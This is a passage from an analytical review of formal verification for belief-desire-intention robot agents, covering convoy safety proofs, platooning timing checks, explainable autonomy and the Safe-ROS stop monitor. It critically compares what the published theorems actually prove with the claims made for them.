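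Suppose the follower is at position x_f with speed v_f, and the leader is at x_l with speed v_l. The follower can accelerate at up to A (here a number, not the action operator) and may take up to ε seconds to react. Every car can brake at a rate of at least b, but some can brake as hard as B. The worst case is that the leader brakes at B just as the follower begins to accelerate:

1. While reacting, the follower travels εv_f + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v_f + Aε.
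2. It then brakes at b, which takes another (v_f + Aε)²/2b. Expanding the square gives v_f²/2b + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv_f).
3. The leader stops after v_l²/2B.

The follower must stop behind the leader, so the condition is

x_f + v_f²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv_f) < x_l + v_l²/2B.

If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², B = 8 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s, the follower needs 90 + 21.35 = 111.35 metres to stop and the leader needs 56.25 metres, so the gap must exceed about 55.1 metres.

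The 2013 preprint by Dennis and colleagues omits the term εv_f from the condition. This term is the distance the follower covers at its original speed while reacting. With the same numbers, the preprint's version requires a gap of only 34.1 metres. A car that relied on it could start accelerating 40 metres behind the leader and be unable to stop in time. The original condition by Loos and colleagues includes the term. The preprint does not show the formula in the simulation's code, so the omission may be only a printing error.

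AJPF's theorem is true with either formula, because the agent accelerates only if it believes `safe`, regardless of how another component produced that belief.

The theorem also covers only part of the rule that Loos and colleagues proved safe. Under their rule, a follower that is too close must brake at b or harder unless it has already stopped. An agent that never did anything would satisfy the theorem, yet its car could coast into the one in front. The group's agent has a plan to brake when `safe` disappears, but the published theorem does not cover that plan. The agent also has to react within ε seconds, and AJPF could not check timing.

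### Adding a clock to the convoy

Timing matters in a convoy of cars because joining and leaving require several vehicles to act in order. In *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) combined AJPF with Uppaal, a model checker for automata with clocks. AJPF was too slow to check several agents at once, and Uppaal could not check the agents' actual code, so the researchers used each tool for a different part of the problem.

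Write V for a vehicle and its surroundings, A for its agent's program and C for communication, with ∥ meaning that components run together. V′ and C′ are over-approximations without clocks. A′ is a simplified agent that keeps only its inputs and outputs. For two vehicles, the theorem requires three results:

- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ satisfies the properties about beliefs and actions.
- V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ satisfies them too.
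- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ satisfies the timing properties.

The complete system, V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂, then satisfies both kinds of property. The argument works because no requirement combines belief with time. A requirement can be that a manoeuvre finishes within five seconds, or that an agent believes the manoeuvre has started, but not that an agent comes to believe something within five seconds. The argument also assumes that the agents reason quickly enough that their delays don't matter. The group's early LEGO rovers responded slowly, which is a reason to measure those delays on a real vehicle.

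With AJPF, the group proved that a car never starts to join until it believes the leader has agreed. The agent verification took around 12 hours. With Uppaal, they checked a leader and three other vehicles in under three seconds. They confirmed, for example, that the car that has to make room has already done so when the joining car receives permission. They also confirmed that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds and leaving takes between 30 and 50.

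Those times do not match the durations given in the paper, which lists 20 ± 5 seconds for changing lane and 10 ± 5 seconds each for adjusting the spacing and closing up to the car in front. Joining involves one lane change, two spacing adjustments and one approach, which add up to 30–70 seconds. Leaving would take 20–40 seconds. The reported results fit if the minimum and maximum for each step are both 5 seconds longer than listed, so the ranges in the model may differ from those in the text.

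Kamali and colleagues built the Uppaal model by hand, so it was important to test whether it matched the agent's program. They wrote formulas describing the model's behaviour and checked them against the real code with AJPF. The test is sensible, but they considered it weaker than generating the model automatically, which they planned to do next.

The verified agent also lacked two procedures, one for keeping the convoy safe during temporary communication delays and one for dissolving it when the delays were too severe. When the group added them, AJPF could no longer verify any property. The omission is serious because cars that drive close together depend on messages from the leader.

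The first convoy proof also assumed that drivers changed lanes safely. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added a controller to handle lane changes. Each car reserves the space it occupies and the space it needs to brake. Before changing lanes, it also claims the space it wants to move into, like using a turn signal. If the claim overlaps another car's claim or reservation, the move could be unsafe.

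An earlier proof covered the spatial controller, and the agent's program stayed almost the same, so the main work was repeating the timing analysis. Being able to reuse earlier results is an advantage of separating decisions from control, since AJPF takes a long time to run. But the paper describes the agent code as unchanged in one place and mentions "minor changes" in another. AJPF's results apply to the exact program it checked, so even a minor change requires another run or an argument that the change does not affect the property.

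## The argument that this architecture makes autonomy trustworthy

The theorems about beliefs support a broader argument, that people have good reason to trust a robot with this design. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) give the fullest version in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a magazine article that shares its title with Dennis's later keynote. In outline:

1. Engineers already have trusted methods for checking control software and hardware.
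2. The new risk is that software takes decisions that a pilot, driver or operator used to take.
3. A BDI agent has explicit reasons for those decisions.
4. Engineers can verify those reasons, explain them to users and show them to a regulator.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster conclude only that the agent will never "knowingly" choose to move toward an unsafe situation. They accept that the robot may still end up in one.

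The Royal Academy of Engineering, which awarded Fisher a chair in 2019, says on its *Professor Michael Fisher* page that his work will lead to a mathematical guarantee that a robot "will always make the safest and most ethical decisions". This leaves out the condition about what the agent believes. "Safest" also implies a comparison with every other option, and in 2013 the group still listed proofs about which option is less likely to end badly as future work. Someone would also have to specify what ethics requires before a model checker could verify that a decision is the "most ethical". The page is a funder's short description of planned research, but anyone who learned of the work there would expect far more than the proofs deliver.

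### Trusted methods for the rest of the robot

The claim about control software is strong for a satellite's feedback controller, which engineers can analyse mathematically, but much weaker for machine learning. The 2013 article's diagram of a typical architecture puts neural networks and genetic algorithms in the control layer with conventional controllers, and prescribes mathematical analysis and simulated tests for all of them.

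A neural network may supply the agent's beliefs. If an image classifier mistakes a crouching worker for a barrel, the agent can follow every verified rule and still drive too close. Fisher now doubts that the usual methods are enough for such components. In *Insulating Robotics from an AI Winter*, Fisher (2025) argues that any case for the correctness of data-driven AI is inherently probabilistic and usually rests on unknown data distributions, so engineers cannot rely on such AI for safety-critical decisions. The unknown distributions are the problem, because an error rate measured on one set of images may not hold in the next building. Probability alone can't be the problem, since a laser scanner has an error rate too.

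The group's best reply is to separate the question of whether the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs from the question of how accurate those beliefs are. Fisher, Dennis and Webster say they address only the first. The separation helps an investigator find what went wrong, but someone deciding whether to stand near the robot needs an answer to both.

### Replacing the pilot

Aircraft safety arguments usually assume that a pilot with the right information will try to keep the aircraft safe, and do not examine the pilot's choices further. Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that engineers can examine an agent's choices in detail. In this respect the agent could face a stricter test than the human it replaces.

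They tried this with an agent for an unmanned aircraft and three of the UK's Rules of the Air. AJPF proved that:

- if the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it believes that its direction is to the right;
- if it believes it is turning as part of navigation near an aerodrome, and does not believe anyone has told it otherwise, it does not believe that its direction is to the right;
- if it believes it is taxiing, it believes it has clearance to taxi.

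The first two requirements conflict if the aircraft meets another head-on while making a routine turn near an aerodrome. Since AJPF proved both, either the program prevents the agent from believing all of this at once or the test inputs never produced the combination. Fisher, Dennis and Webster say that this kind of work can expose inconsistencies in the rules, which is a benefit of having to write them down.

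But besides choosing between options, pilots notice when an instrument looks wrong or when something happens that no rule covers. In *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025) report on a workshop with six UK regulatory and assurance bodies. One group there made a similar point about railways, where human-operated systems can often handle trespassers better than an autonomous robot can.

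Programmers also leave things out. In one version of the satellite agent, a request to move to a new position could arrive while the satellite was recovering from a burst fuel line, and the agent would then try to go to two places at once. The group found this bug when a proof failed. Model checking is good at finding such omissions, but only if they violate a property that someone thought to state. AJPF cannot check how an agent handles trespassers, for example, unless someone writes a requirement about them.

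### What counts as a reason

Fisher, Dennis and Webster want to distinguish a robot that causes harm by accident from one that knew about the danger and went ahead. They express the requirement as

B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬Iφ.

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. On this view, an agent with inaccurate beliefs is "innocent".

An agent can, however, satisfy this formula through ignorance. The satellite agent's plan for a burst line consists of a trigger, a guard and an action. It contains no belief about what might happen after the valves move, so the agent has nothing to disregard. The programmer had reasons for thinking the plan was safe, but those reasons are not in the program. (AJPF also cannot check the formula in this form because of its restriction on B.) The agent does make explicit which belief triggered which plan. This is useful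 to an investigator, though it is less than a reason in the ordinary sense.

The agent's size is another concern. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Muehlhauser asked whether 100,000 rules would be any more transparent than 100,000 nodes in a probabilistic network. Fisher thought that rules stay fairly transparent as their number grows but that proofs do not scale so well, so his group keeps the agent as small as possible. Separate modules produce the plans, and the agent chooses among them. The agent can then explain why it preferred one route to another, but it cannot explain why the planner offered those two.

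### Explaining a decision

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a way to turn an agent's beliefs and plans into answers for operators and inspectors. All the robot's information passes through, or is copied to, a "Central Executive" made up of a BDI agent and an Explainer. The Explainer stores sensor data, the resulting beliefs, and the plan they triggered.

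Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of a rover in a nuclear waste store. An operator asks why it went to Waypoint C instead of Waypoint B, and the Explainer answers that the sensors indicated an obstacle on the way to B. An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to Waypoint X. The agent would try the instruction without moving the robot, and the Explainer would report that X is too close to a storage drum. This second kind of question is attractive because it would let an inspector test the safety rules before anyone switches on the motors. They had not yet built the system, and the dry run would probably require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle.

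An explanation can correctly describe the agent's reasoning even when the agent's belief about the world is false. If the rover mistook dust on a lens for an obstacle, its answer would still give the real reason it turned. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest also showing the operator an image of the supposed obstacle. This seems the most practical remedy, since the operator can then check the belief as well as the reasoning.

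Whether explanations make people trust a robot is a separate, empirical question. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) compared full explanations with shorter ones that answer "why this instead of that?" In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, one of which is that a colleague was not in her office. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

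Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Each person received full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Neither kind significantly increased trust compared with no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read none. Median trust was about half a point higher on a five-point scale with contrastive explanations than with full ones.

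That weakens the idea that explanation brings trust, but explanations could still be useful. Because the systems in the study were trustworthy, it could not test whether an explanation helps people notice a bad decision, which matters more to a nuclear inspector than feeling reassured.

### Few developers use BDI languages

BDI languages have had little uptake, even among people who build software agents. In *Future Directions in Agent Programming*, Logan cites a 2014 survey in which only 10% of mature applications clearly used a BDI platform. Logan argues that this is because the languages help a program select prewritten plans and recover from some failures, but leave too much else to the developer, such as which of several suitable plans to prefer and how to stop two goals interfering, as happened with the satellite that tried to go to two places.

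The survey is old, but *An Extended BDI Case Study Toward Campus Mail Delivery* still describes BDI applications in robotics as often limited in scope and mostly confined to simulation. *Evaluating BDI Agents in ROS* (2025) outlines experiments to compare BDI agents with a Python program, so researchers are still measuring the practical trade-off. *Enhanced agent-oriented programming for robot teams* (2025), by Silvestre, Becker and colleagues including Fisher, gives some encouraging evidence. The agent's code grew by only about 17% when they added wind, limited batteries and limited fire retardant to a scenario with a team of firefighting drones.

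Fisher told Muehlhauser that aerospace and automotive engineers were increasingly giving high-level decisions to a separate module, whatever they called it, though his evidence was anecdotal. A company can copy this separation without using a BDI language. But AJPF checks agent programs, so a company that wrote its decision module in ordinary C++ would need another way to verify it.

### Safe-ROS, an agent that can only stop the robot

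Participants in the regulators' workshop also discussed what evidence an assurance case should contain. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a property such as safety. They wanted simulations and physical tests, explicit assumptions about the robot and its environment, guarantees that operators can intervene, and tests showing that the AI and the safety system are independent.

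In *Safe-ROS*, which Fisher did not co-author, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a robot with that last requirement in mind. The robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, inspects a nuclear store using standard ROS navigation software, which nobody has formally verified. A Gwendolen agent acts as a "safety instrumented function", a term from the nuclear and chemical industries for a component that takes a specific action when a hazard appears. Its one requirement is that the robot stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

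The stop works as follows:

1. A laser scanner produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, which a ROS program flattens into a two-dimensional scan.
2. A Java program outside ROS receives the scan and finds the shortest distance in it.
3. If this is below 0.05 metres, the Java program gives the agent the belief `too_close`.
4. The agent's only plan responds by performing `stop_moving` and then adding the belief `stopped`.
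5. `stop_moving` sends a stop signal to an interceptor, a Python program between the navigation software and the wheels.
6. The interceptor replaces the navigation software's speed commands with zero.

The Java program acts as an abstraction engine with a single threshold. Laser scans measure distance from the sensor, and the published excerpt does not account for how far the robot's body extends beyond the sensor. Unless another part of the code corrects for this, the robot could touch an obstacle before the shortest measured distance fell to 5 cm.

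Benjumea and colleagues used AJPF to prove

□(B too_close → ◇B stopped).

Whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped. "Eventually" replaces the original "immediately" because AJPF cannot check explicit times. This matters because a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 cm in a tenth of a second.

The theorem is also weaker than it looks. The agent adds `stopped` itself after sending the command, so it would believe it had stopped even if the wheels kept turning. The published excerpt of the test environment randomly supplies `stopped` but never `too_close`. If the full environment were the same, the agent would never believe it was too close, and the property would hold even for an agent with no plans. The excerpt may omit the line that supplies `too_close`. In that case the property should still hold, because the single plan leads directly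 to `stopped`, but a reader can see that from three lines of code.

The team used Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover, to prove that the interceptor outputs zero speed while a stop request is active and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. The proof covers a Dafny model of the Python program, and the two seem to differ in one respect. Benjumea and colleagues write that normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive, but the model keeps the last signal it received, so a lack of new signals would never release the stop.

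The tests are better evidence that the robot stops. In a simulated waste store, the robot had to visit three inspection points and return. The agent intervened so often that the team adjusted the navigation software to keep its paths away from unsafe areas, and the agent still had to intervene several times. In the laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold, although the paper doesn't give the number of trials.

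Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that the AJPF proof does not cover perception errors, message delays or faulty motors, and that nobody has verified the ROS communication software or the operating system to safety standards. They have therefore not shown that the whole robot is safe. Stopping may also be dangerous if the robot halts beside a hazard. They also accept that a hardware cut-off could do the agent's current job. An agent would be more useful for behaviour such as guiding the robot back to a door, which they leave for later.

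This agent can only interrupt the mission, whereas the satellite and convoy agents directed it. Fisher had told Muehlhauser that a monitor that blocks unsafe actions could count as a kind of hybrid agent architecture, so the change fits his view. The change has clear advantages, since the verified program can be tiny, engineers can add it to navigation software they already use, and regulators are familiar with separate safety functions.

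But the proof now covers very little of what the robot decides. The agent cannot explain why the robot took a particular route, because it did not choose the route, and it responds only to hazards that someone anticipated. In the prototype, the agent is also not fully independent of the navigation system. Both run on the same computer and use the same scan, so if the scan misses an object, both could fail. Benjumea and colleagues intend the final design to have separate processors and redundant sensors, which would address this much better than another proof about the agent.

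### What Fisher recommends now

In his 2025 article, Fisher recommends that symbolic components make all critical decisions in a robot, so that engineers can strongly verify them. By symbolic he means rules, logical deduction and similar methods, including some newer combinations with neural networks. He also wants the UK government to treat robotics as distinct from data-driven AI, partly because he expects a collapse of confidence in AI that could damage robotics too. His views have some reach because he spends 40% of his time on secondment to a government department, advising on robotics.

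The article also describes the practical uses of data-driven AI as apparently limited to recognising and generating patterns. That description is now badly out of date, but his recommendation for robots does not depend on it, because a very capable system can still lack the kind of guarantee he wants. It is harder to determine which decisions are critical. Safe-ROS has a symbolic component for stopping the robot, while unverified software chooses the route. This would meet his recommendation only if the choice of route were never critical, but it could be critical in a building with radiation hot spots.

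Fisher still works on BDI agents, but his recent work on assurance does not depend on AJPF. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses RoboChart, a modelling notation for robots, with the FDR4 model checker to check functional behaviour, and PRISM to calculate probabilities. Like the convoy's Uppaal model, these models need separate evidence that they match the code.

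Their main concern is that an assurance case goes out of date, so they propose updating it during design, during operation and after any change to the robot. When someone changes a PRISM property or obtains a new result, a tool automatically regenerates the part of the case that relies on it, but updates from RoboChart still require manual links. During operation, monitors would check the assumptions behind the proofs and reopen a claim if an assumption failed or confidence fell below a set level, such as 0.95. This could help with false beliefs, because a proof that assumes a working sensor would no longer count once a monitor detected a fault. So far the team has carried out only the design stage.

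Their example is another nuclear inspection robot, whose controller has three modes. In Patrol mode, the robot follows its route. If the radiation dose rate exceeds a first threshold, the controller switches to Caution and slows the robot. Above a second threshold, it switches to Emergency Retrieval and halts the robot until someone recovers it. Abeywickrama and colleagues say slowing down limits radiation exposure. But at a constant dose rate, driving the same stretch at half the speed doubles the dose, and halting leaves the robot where the radiation is strong. There may be good reasons for both rules, but a model checker can only confirm that the controller follows them.

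The controller also ignores operators' commands in Caution and Emergency Retrieval, to prevent unsafe overrides. But the regulators' workshop had asked for guarantees that operators can intervene when necessary. A designer has to decide whether preventing unsafe overrides or allowing intervention matters more in a given situation, and then persuade a regulator that the decision is right.
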